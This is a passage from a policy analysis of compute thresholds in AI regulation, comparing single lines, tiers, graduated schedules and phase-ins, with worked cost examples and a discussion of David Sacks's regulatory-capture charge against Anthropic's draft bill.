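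The starting point of a graduated schedule may still cause trouble. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* reports that individuals and firms in South Africa seem to treat the point where tax first becomes payable as if it were a notch. If AI developers behaved the same way, some would stop at 10^24 operations to stay out of the system, even though the first operation beyond that would add almost nothing to their obligations.

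Taxpayers also relabelled their income. Pakistan taxed people at a higher rate if more than half of their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found a cluster of people whose self-employment share was just under half. AI developers could relabel compute in a similar way wherever a law counts some kinds but not others.

A threshold also gives developers no reason to hold back once they have crossed it. The forum post *brackets are a bad way to regulate* makes this complaint about American drug sentences, which carry the same five-year mandatory minimum for 500 grams of cocaine as for nearly 5 kilograms. Likewise, a company that has passed the highest threshold in an AI law can train a model a hundred times as large without taking on any further duties.

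### Whether AI developers stop short of a line

AI developers are few and well advised, so they are unlikely to overlook a notch the way Pakistani wage earners did. The strength of their incentive to stay below the threshold depends on what they would give up by training a smaller model.

To get a rough idea, assume that every doubling of a run is worth the same amount to a developer, and that without the law it would choose the most profitable size. Let x be that size divided by 10^25. At $14 million per 10^25 operations, a developer that stops at the line instead loses

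$14 million × (x ln x − x + 1)

A developer that wanted a run of 1.2 × 10^25 would lose only about $0.26 million by stopping at 10^25, and would avoid a $2 million duty. The loss from stopping there reaches $2 million for a planned run of about 1.58 × 10^25. Developers planning runs between those two sizes would therefore do better to stop at 10^25.

The same $2 million duty matters much less at 10^26, because the run costs ten times as much. Only developers that wanted a run up to 17% above the line would be tempted to stay below it. The duty therefore gives developers little reason to redesign a frontier model, and would give them even less at 10^27. A $20 million annual audit would have the same effect at 10^26 as the $2 million duty has at 10^25. These results depend on an invented value for compute, but a notch matters more when the duty is expensive relative to the run.

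There seems to be no published evidence that an AI developer has limited a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers may train only up to the threshold and so release models that are more error-prone and biased than necessary, but they cite no case of this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also warns that developers may game fixed thresholds, and suggests thresholds that change over time. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments set these thresholds.

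One reason to expect little bunching is that each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a line slightly above current models suits how the industry grows, because a developer can't reach the next generation with only a few percent more compute. This argument was stronger when every known model was below 10^26. Companies now release models of many sizes, so some will be close to any line a legislature picks.

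Bunching would also be hard to detect from outside. Kleven and Waseem needed official tax records because surveys contain too many errors to reveal it. Outside estimates of training compute are less accurate than most surveys, and there are few models to count. If a typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations can easily appear in the data at 1.3 × 10^25. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models gave no figures for individual models, so it doesn't show whether bunching occurs. Developers' notifications to the European Commission won't show this either, because a company that stays below the threshold doesn't have to notify.

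### What it costs to settle the rule in advance

Another argument for fixed lines is that they can cost less to apply. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content an official or court supplies after someone has acted. A rule usually costs more to write because somebody has to do the research first, but a standard usually costs more to use because a developer has to work out what it means and an official later has to decide whether the developer was right. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law will apply.

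Suppose it costs $5 million to research and adopt a compute line, and $1 million to adopt a phrase such as "high-impact capabilities". Classifying a model costs $10,000 under the line and $500,000 under the phrase. The line is cheaper overall if the number of models is greater than

($5 million − $1 million) / ($500,000 − $10,000) ≈ 8

At these prices, the line would be far cheaper even at the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, which is about 100 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If officials had to repeat the $5 million of research every year to keep up with the technology, about ten models a year would still justify it. A standard would be better for a rare event, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The law might apply only once or twice, so there would be little point in writing detailed rules for every way the event might happen.

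Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters for training runs because a developer that learns only after release that its model needed stronger protection against theft can no longer protect it during training.

These arguments support a graduated schedule as much as a single step. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two features of a law, how finely it distinguishes between cases and when lawmakers or courts decide what it requires. The schedule differs from the step only in making finer distinctions.

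The logarithm in a graduated schedule is easy to calculate, but lawmakers would have to defend its starting point and slope, when they already struggle to defend a single threshold. Many more developers would also have to measure their compute carefully. Kolber accepts that the cost of deciding cases, the need to give people fair notice and the wish to limit officials' discretion can each justify some jumps in the law. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, counts predictability among the law's values, along with fairness and proportionality. A schedule is predictable for a company with good records, but a small laboratory that just wants to know whether the law applies to it would do better with a single line far above its largest model.

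### Which duties can grow

| Duty | Can it grow with size? |
|---|---|
| Fees | Yes, from zero |
| Fines | Yes, as a share of revenue |
| Outside testing and audits | Yes, above a minimum that makes them worth starting |
| Regular risk reports | Yes, in steps, such as from yearly to quarterly |
| Security | Partly, since some protections work only when complete |
| Notice of a training run | No |
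| Incident reports | Hardly, although deadlines can vary |
| A ban on training | No |

Financial obligations are the easiest to graduate because they can be set at any amount. Anthropic proposes fines that rise with a company's revenue and with repeated violations, so the amount depends on the company's conduct as well as its size.

Audits can vary in depth. An auditor could examine 10 projects at one company and 30 at another, or spend more weeks trying to draw dangerous abilities out of a larger model. But a very light audit can do harm if it gives the public false confidence. A regulator should set a minimum level of access and skill for every audit, and graduate only the requirements above that minimum.

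A graduated rule can require more frequent reports as risk grows. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months and suggests that more frequent reports may be needed if AI progress accelerates. The burden would then depend on how fast the industry is changing. A company's size may matter less for how often it should report, since an old report on a large model that has hardly changed is still fairly accurate.

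Security obligations are harder to graduate. Anthropic proposes that developers scale their security programmes to the consequences of a theft or other compromise, and that outside evaluators with risky kinds of access do the same. In principle this matches effort to danger, but a thief needs only one way in, so a company that protects its servers but not its employees' passwords has much less than half the protection it needs. "Scaled to the consequences" is also a standard, so someone would have to judge whether a company had met it. A law could instead define a few security levels and require a higher one at each of several thresholds.

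Anthropic's framework also requires a company to publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area than any it has released before, or about as capable with materially weaker safeguards. The duty is still all-or-nothing, but comparing a model with the developer's earlier ones tracks changes in risk more closely than a compute line does. The word "materially" again leaves room for dispute.

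Limits on release are more flexible than a ban on training, which either applies to a run or doesn't. For example, a government could let a developer offer a model to 100 vetted customers before allowing general access. Anthropic's framework includes a power to restrict use of a released model "as needed" to reduce catastrophic risk, so the restriction could be narrow or broad.

Some duties can't be graduated but are so light that they barely need a threshold, such as telling regulators the truth and not punishing employees who report dangers. A law could apply both to every AI developer, so neither would create a notch.

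### Tiers, phase-ins and presumptions

The smaller jumps of a tiered rule reduce avoidance less than one might expect. If the $2 million duty were split into two duties of $1 million, at 10^25 and 10^26, then under the model above, developers that wanted a run up to 40% over the first line would still have a reason to shrink it to stay below, compared with up to 58% for the full duty. Halving the jump narrows this range by only about a third because a developer loses very little by making a small cut to its run. At the second line, only developers that wanted a run up to about 12% over would have a reason to shrink it.

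Tiers work best for duties that are all-or-nothing, because each duty can start at the model size where its benefits justify the burden. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 took this approach. It would have required developers of smaller models to register them in advance and run benchmark tests, and developers of larger models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. If a law had enough separate duties, each with its own threshold, the total burden would rise in many small steps.

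Bank regulation shows how large firms respond to tiers. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has supervisors score the world's most important banks on their size, complexity and links with other banks. The score puts each bank in a bracket that determines how much extra capital it must hold, from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, moving up by half a percentage point means holding $5 billion more capital. The Committee has raised concerns that some banks shrink temporarily around the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. Banks are a better guide to AI developers than Pakistani wage earners are, because they are sophisticated companies with a lot at stake.

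A developer can't temporarily reduce the compute used in a finished training run, because training compute is cumulative. Developers can more easily shift revenue and spending from one year to the next. A test that covers 36 months, as in the FRONTIER Act, makes such shifts less rewarding.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a fixed line of 45 million monthly users for its extra duties but graduates the supervision fee, which is easier to scale. Once the European Commission designates a platform, the company has four months to comply with the duties. The yearly fee rises with the platform's number of users and can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A platform loses its designation only after a full year below 45 million users.

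The four months are a phase-in over time. They give a company time to hire staff and set up procedures, but they do little to reduce the temptation to stay below the line, because the eventual duty is the same. A phase-in by size would reduce that temptation more. In the worked example, a law could limit a developer's share of the $2 million to 10% of what it spends on compute above 10^25. A developer at 3 × 10^24 would owe nothing, one at 1.05 × 10^25 would pay $70,000, and one at about 2.4 × 10^25 or more would pay the full amount. On the same assumptions as before, only developers that wanted a run up to 10% above the line would stop at the line instead.

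This works even for a duty that can't be divided. Every model above the line would get a full evaluation, and a public fund would pay whatever the developer didn't. The government would have to find the money and might be reluctant to subsidise AI companies. But only developers of models trained with between 1 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would qualify, and a levy on the largest developers could cover the cost.

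The cost of running a rebuttable presumption depends on how many developers contest it. At the earlier prices, if one developer in ten contested its classification at a cost of $500,000, the average cost per model would be $60,000, compared with $500,000 if officials had to judge every model. The saving disappears if nearly every developer contests. With $2 million at stake, a developer should be willing to spend $500,000 contesting whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of winning. A presumption therefore stays cheap only if regulators make clear early which arguments will succeed, or if the duty costs so little that few developers fight it.

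## Effects on universities, small developers and large companies

A university department that runs 64 H100 chips for a month at 40% utilisation performs about 6.6 × 10^22 operations:

64 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22

This is about 150 times less than the European threshold for systemic risk and 1,500 times less than the American one. At the same pace, the department would need more than 12 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25. It would reach 10^23, the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, in about six weeks. An ordinary academic group can therefore cross only the lowest threshold in force, which carries fairly light duties.

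Publicly funded supercomputers can do far more. The table shows how long three large ones would take to reach each threshold if a single training run used the whole machine at 40% utilisation.

| Machine | Chips | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department cluster | 64 H100 | 12.5 years | 125 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | 54 days | 18 months |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 37,632 MI250X | 20 days | 7 months |
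| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 GH200 | 12 days | 4 months |

Hundreds of projects share a national supercomputer, so none has the whole machine for months. But a project with a tenth of JUPITER's capacity for a year could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold.

One academic project, Apertus, has already come close to the European threshold. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model in 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which the design formula converts to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two thirds of the threshold. A successor trained with twice the compute would cross it.

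A single line at 10^25 would not cover Apertus. The graduated schedule from the previous section, which starts at 10^24 and reaches $2 million at 10^25, would cost the project about $1.6 million, or 18% of what renting its chips would cost. A schedule that starts low is therefore a greater risk to academics than a single line. Tiers would suit Apertus's successor well if the first tier required only a notice and a short report, which a university could write without hiring anyone.

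### Exemptions for academic research

The clearest exemption for universities was in New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, which said that accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended act may not keep this wording, because lawmakers rewrote the definitions on the model of California's SB 53, which has no such clause. A university planning a very large training run in New York would need to check the amended text.

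The phrase "to the extent" lets a court treat a university's physics model as exempt but apply the law to the same model once the university licenses it to a drug company. The AI Act's exemption for scientific research also ends when a model gains another purpose.

Without an exemption for universities, a revenue test can place them under the stricter rules. Large American research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and SB 53 counts revenue of every kind. A university that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could fall in the upper tier with OpenAI, while a start-up with $400 million in AI sales and a larger model stayed in the lower one. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would both spare the university, because their tests are also based on AI spending or count only AI revenue. No university is known to have trained a model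 of that size, but that could change, since SB 53 also plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers.

A university exemption is harder to apply to joint projects with companies. Suppose a company lends a university enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, the university's researchers train the model, and the company builds a product on it a year later. If the exemption depends on who trained the model, nobody has any duties during training, when the model may be easiest to steal. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act partly addressed this by treating a company that received full rights to a frontier model, with the seller keeping none, as its developer. A company could avoid becoming the developer by licensing the model and leaving ownership with the university.

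Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium will usually count as the provider of its model, though the consortium itself may in some cases. That gives partners a reason to choose their coordinator carefully. A better exemption would depend on what happens to the model. It could cover a training run while the weights stay with researchers, and end as soon as a company gets access to them for its own business.

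Academics more often modify a large open model than train one. Under the EU's one-third rule, a group that did not know the original compute of a systemic-risk model could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 operations on it before the rule applied, which would take the 64 chips about four years. The rule most affects people who adapt the least powerful models, because they reach the limit much sooner. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion tokens, took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and the same chips would pass a third of that in 25 days. If the group then supplied the result commercially, it would have the modest duties of documenting its changes and summarising its new training data.

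### Fixed and scaling costs

A small company's burden depends mainly on which costs do not vary with company size. Writing a safety framework, setting up an incident-reporting channel and hiring someone who understands the law cost nearly as much for a company with one model as for one with ten. The costs of testing, securing data centers and investigating incidents grow with the number of models, chips and users.

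The best official figures come from the Commission's work on the AI Act in 2021, before the text covered general-purpose models. Its impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that a new quality management system, the internal procedures the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

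A company that sells one such system would pay more for the procedures than the system is worth, while one that sells a hundred would pay 1% to 2% of their combined value. These forecasts are for a different kind of product, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier safety framework costs. They are a better guide to how costs fall on newcomers, for whom fixed costs dominated even though the cost per system was small. The independent experts who wrote the Code of Practice in 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models comply accepted that small companies may need simplified ways to do so, but someone still has to write even a simplified framework.

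To see how the shape of a rule changes this burden, suppose that the full set of duties costs $1.5 million plus 0.5% of a developer's compute spending, and that compute costs $14 million per 10^25 operations, as before. The next table compares three designs:

- a single line at 10^25
- two tiers, with a $300,000 duty at 10^25 and the full duties at 10^26
- a line at 10^25 with the phase-in from the previous section, which limits the developer's share to 10% of its compute spending above the line and leaves the rest to a public fund

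| Training run | Single line | Two tiers | Line with phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 × 10^25 | $1.57 million (10.7% of compute spending) | $0.3 million (2%) | $0.07 million (0.5%) |
| 1.05 × 10^26 | $2.24 million (1.5%) | $2.24 million (1.5%) | $2.24 million (1.5%) |
| 10^27 | $8.5 million (0.6%) | $8.5 million (0.6%) | $8.5 million (0.6%) |

Under the single line, the largest developer pays over five times as much as the smallest covered one, but only about one-eighteenth as much relative to its compute spending. Both alternatives remove most of the gap in relative cost without changing anything for the largest runs.

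Established companies have a larger advantage than the table shows. A large company that has already paid the fixed cost can add another model of 1.05 × 10^25 operations for about $74,000 in extra compliance, while a start-up pays $1.57 million for its first. If the two models compete for the same customers, the law gives the large company a cost advantage of about $1.5 million. A threshold based only on compute creates this advantage, which is behind many complaints about AI rules.

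Exempting the smallest companies moves the problem of compliance costs up to companies just large enough to lose the exemption. The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang measured how much of American employers' wage bills went to complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014. The share peaked at establishments with around 500 employees. In AI, the burden may be heaviest for a developer with a few hundred staff, a model just above the compute threshold and revenue just over $500 million.

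Developers that release their weights face additional problems. In Europe, an open-weight provider below 10^25 is exempt from some of the documentation duties. It loses that exemption when it takes on the systemic-risk duties, so its obligations increase more than a closed developer's. It also can't see what people do with downloaded copies, which makes a duty to report incidents hard to meet, and it can't obey an order to restrict a model that is already on thousands of other people's computers. Neither tiers nor a schedule would help with these monitoring and recall problems. A duty to test the model before release would suit these developers better than duties that assume they can monitor and recall it.

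### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. Regulatory capture here means a company shaping the rules to serve itself, for example by backing duties that it can afford and its rivals can't. In October 2025, he wrote of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side.

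In August 2026, Sacks attacked the idea of an AI body like FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He attributed the idea to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI" and predicted that models would queue for tests while China pulled ahead. Raising a compute threshold would shorten that queue but would not address his objection to having a queue at all.

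In his milder mid-October post, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he accepted that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. By 30 November, he was arguing that the 10^25 line had the "practical effect of sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible", as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that agrees with him. He added that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". According to EconoTimes, he had argued earlier that smaller, focused models put pressure on the big laboratories by being cheaper and faster, so he also sees rules that burden those models as a threat to price competition.

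The framework that Anthropic published in June applies only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a financial one. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no duties. Because only rich companies would have duties, the framework would raise costs for large laboratories but not for the start-up, so it doesn't support the claim about small companies.

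Sacks was describing the draft bill, however, and its text matters more than the framework's. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the version last edited on 29 September has both a 10^25 compute line and a $500 million revenue test. That settles the doubt about whether the draft kept any money test. It leaves open how the two fit together, and the answer decides whether Sacks is right:

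| How the tests combine | Duties of the start-up |
|---|---|
| A developer must pass both, as in the June framework | None |
| Compute alone triggers light duties, and revenue adds the heavy ones, as in SB 53 | Some |
| Either test is enough | All |

Anthropic's statement that the bill represents the framework's proposals points to the first reading. The second is also plausible, because thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* describes the bill as similar to the FRONTIER Act, whose lowest tier depends on compute alone. The third is unlikely because it would cover large companies that have never trained a big model. If the second reading is correct, Sacks is right that the bill would burden small developers but exaggerates when he says they would bear the full regime.

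His claim about fine-tuning is also only partly right. The framework applies to companies that "develop" models above the line, but it doesn't specify whether fine-tuning somebody else's model counts as developing it. A carefully drafted bill would settle this. Either way, the money test would exempt nearly every start-up, because it covers only enterprises that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

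Sacks's argument is stronger about what will happen "eventually", the word he used in October. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold only for inflation, while AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that doubled every year would exceed the threshold in a little over three years. It would no longer be small, but it might still be far behind the leading companies.

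OhmyNews infers from the hundredfold gap between leading models and the proposed line that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 makes this doubtful. A threshold of 10^27 would exclude those models, and might exclude the whole company if its largest run fell short, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have good reason to support it.

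McCandlish's point that the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most developers is only weak evidence against the charge of self-interest. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, all above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would add eight reports, costing $1.6 million at the $200,000 per report assumed earlier. That is a small expense for a company that can train ten such models. The lower line would burden Anthropic more if it also made such models subject to outside evaluation or to orders blocking their release.

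### Capture from the other direction

Supporters of stricter rules have accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite. thezvi argues that its policy team protected the company's business interests at the expense of safety by offering Congress weak enforcement in return for overriding state laws. He quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as saying that the draft is weaker than existing state law in areas such as internal use and reporting deadlines. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but objects that the government would not license the auditors. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expects unlicensed auditors to compete by being cheap and undemanding.

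*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. He lists four main criticisms, none of them about the compute line: the override of state law, the burden of proof for blocking a model, the level of harm that justifies a block, and whether the draft takes account of the summer's incidents. He promises to revise the language on state law and says the company is still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

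The two accusations concern different parts of the bill, so either could be true without the other. Sacks thinks the duties reach too many companies, while the safety advocates think the duties are too light for the few companies that matter. The evidence so far from the text gives more support to the safety advocates. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and the draft's critics can point to provisions that fall short of this. The draft would support Sacks's accusation only if it dropped or loosened the money test, and nobody has published a passage that does so.

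The mechanism Sacks describes can occur. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, according to the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Much of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018. The law applies to companies of nearly every size, so the study gives more reason to worry about a compute threshold alone than about one combined with a money test.

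OhmyNews also finds the timing of Amodei's essay suspicious, because Google's Gemini 4 had just been praised as better than Claude at coding, and a company that is falling behind gains from slowing everyone down. This suspicion has some merit. But Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei also announced a delay of six weeks or more to his company's next training run because of worries about security and alignment. Delaying alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Neither fact helps much in deciding whether 10^25 is the right number. A self-interested company can propose a good rule, and legislators can judge the proposal by asking who pays, who is exempt and who can change the terms later.

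### What large companies want from a line

A company training models with 10^27 operations will be above any line under discussion. The choice of threshold mainly affects how many of its smaller models need reports, and whether the rule is fixed or graduated makes little difference to its costs. Under the previous section's schedule, a run of 10^27 operations would cost $6 million in duties, compared with $1.4 billion in compute.

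Large companies care more about predictability, and with a precise line they know before they start a run which duties will follow. Official discretion is the main threat to this predictability. Bullock suggests that a company that distrusts the executive branch might reasonably want weaker emergency powers, since those are the powers a president could most easily turn against a developer he dislikes. Anthropic proposes to limit this discretion by requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, with a fast route to court. This is a good principle, but it depends on measuring capability well enough to tell when two models are equal.

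Secrecy is a stronger reason for large companies to prefer a line or tiers. A published list of models above 10^26 operations reveals only that each one crossed the line. A graduated charge can reveal the size of the run, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate the size from the charge. Under the same schedule, a charge of $5.2 million corresponds to a run of 4 × 10^26 operations. A rival that knows both the size of a run and the quality of the model can estimate how efficient the company's methods are. Even if charges were rounded to the nearest half million dollars, a rival could narrow the size of the run to a range whose top is only about 1.8 times its bottom, so regulators would do better to keep individual charges confidential. Anthropic's framework would already forbid outside evaluators to disclose the size, cost or architecture of a model.

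A large company can also plan around a fixed threshold more easily. It can move a project into a smaller model, delay a training run until the threshold is reviewed, or ask its lawyers which operations count. A university or start-up with one big run has none of these options. At thresholds of 10^26 operations and above, avoiding the rules saves too little to justify training a weaker model, so this advantage matters mainly at lower thresholds, where large companies compete with small ones.

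Large companies can also try to change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Meta put $65 million into a campaign on AI policy in the midterm elections, then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a post quoted by thezvi.

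The form of a rule affects who gains from lobbying to change it. Moving a single line from 10^25 to 10^26 frees a company with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations from the whole $2 million duty, so it has a strong reason to lobby, while its larger rivals have almost none. Under the schedule, moving the starting point from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 saves every developer above the new starting point the same $0.6 million. These developers gain no advantage over one another, but they all benefit from lobbying together. A legislature that adopts a schedule should therefore expect fewer requests for special treatment and more united pressure for a higher starting point.

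### Gains and losses under each design

| Design | Universities | Small and open-weight developers | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line at 10^25 | Departments gain; projects on national supercomputers lose | Those just above the line lose most, because fixed costs are heavy for them | Gain an advantage over new entrants; more of their models need reports |
| Single line at 10^26 | Nearly all gain | Nearly all gain | Gain if they train efficiently, since capable models can stay below the line |
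| Compute line with a test of total revenue | Rich universities lose if they train a very large model | Gain until their revenue passes the test | Bear the heavy duties |
| Compute line with a test of AI revenue or AI spending | Gain | Gain; fast-growing companies lose later | Bear nearly all the duties |
| Tiers | Gain if the first tier asks only for a notice and a short report | Gain compared with a single low line; still face some jumps | Little change in cost; run sizes stay mostly secret |
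| Graduated schedule from 10^24 | Large public projects lose; departments are unaffected | Those below 10^25 lose; those just above it avoid a jump | Pay more, but little for their size; may reveal the size of their runs |
| Line at 10^25 with a phase-in and a public fund | Gain | Gain most just above the line | Lose if a levy on them pays for the fund |
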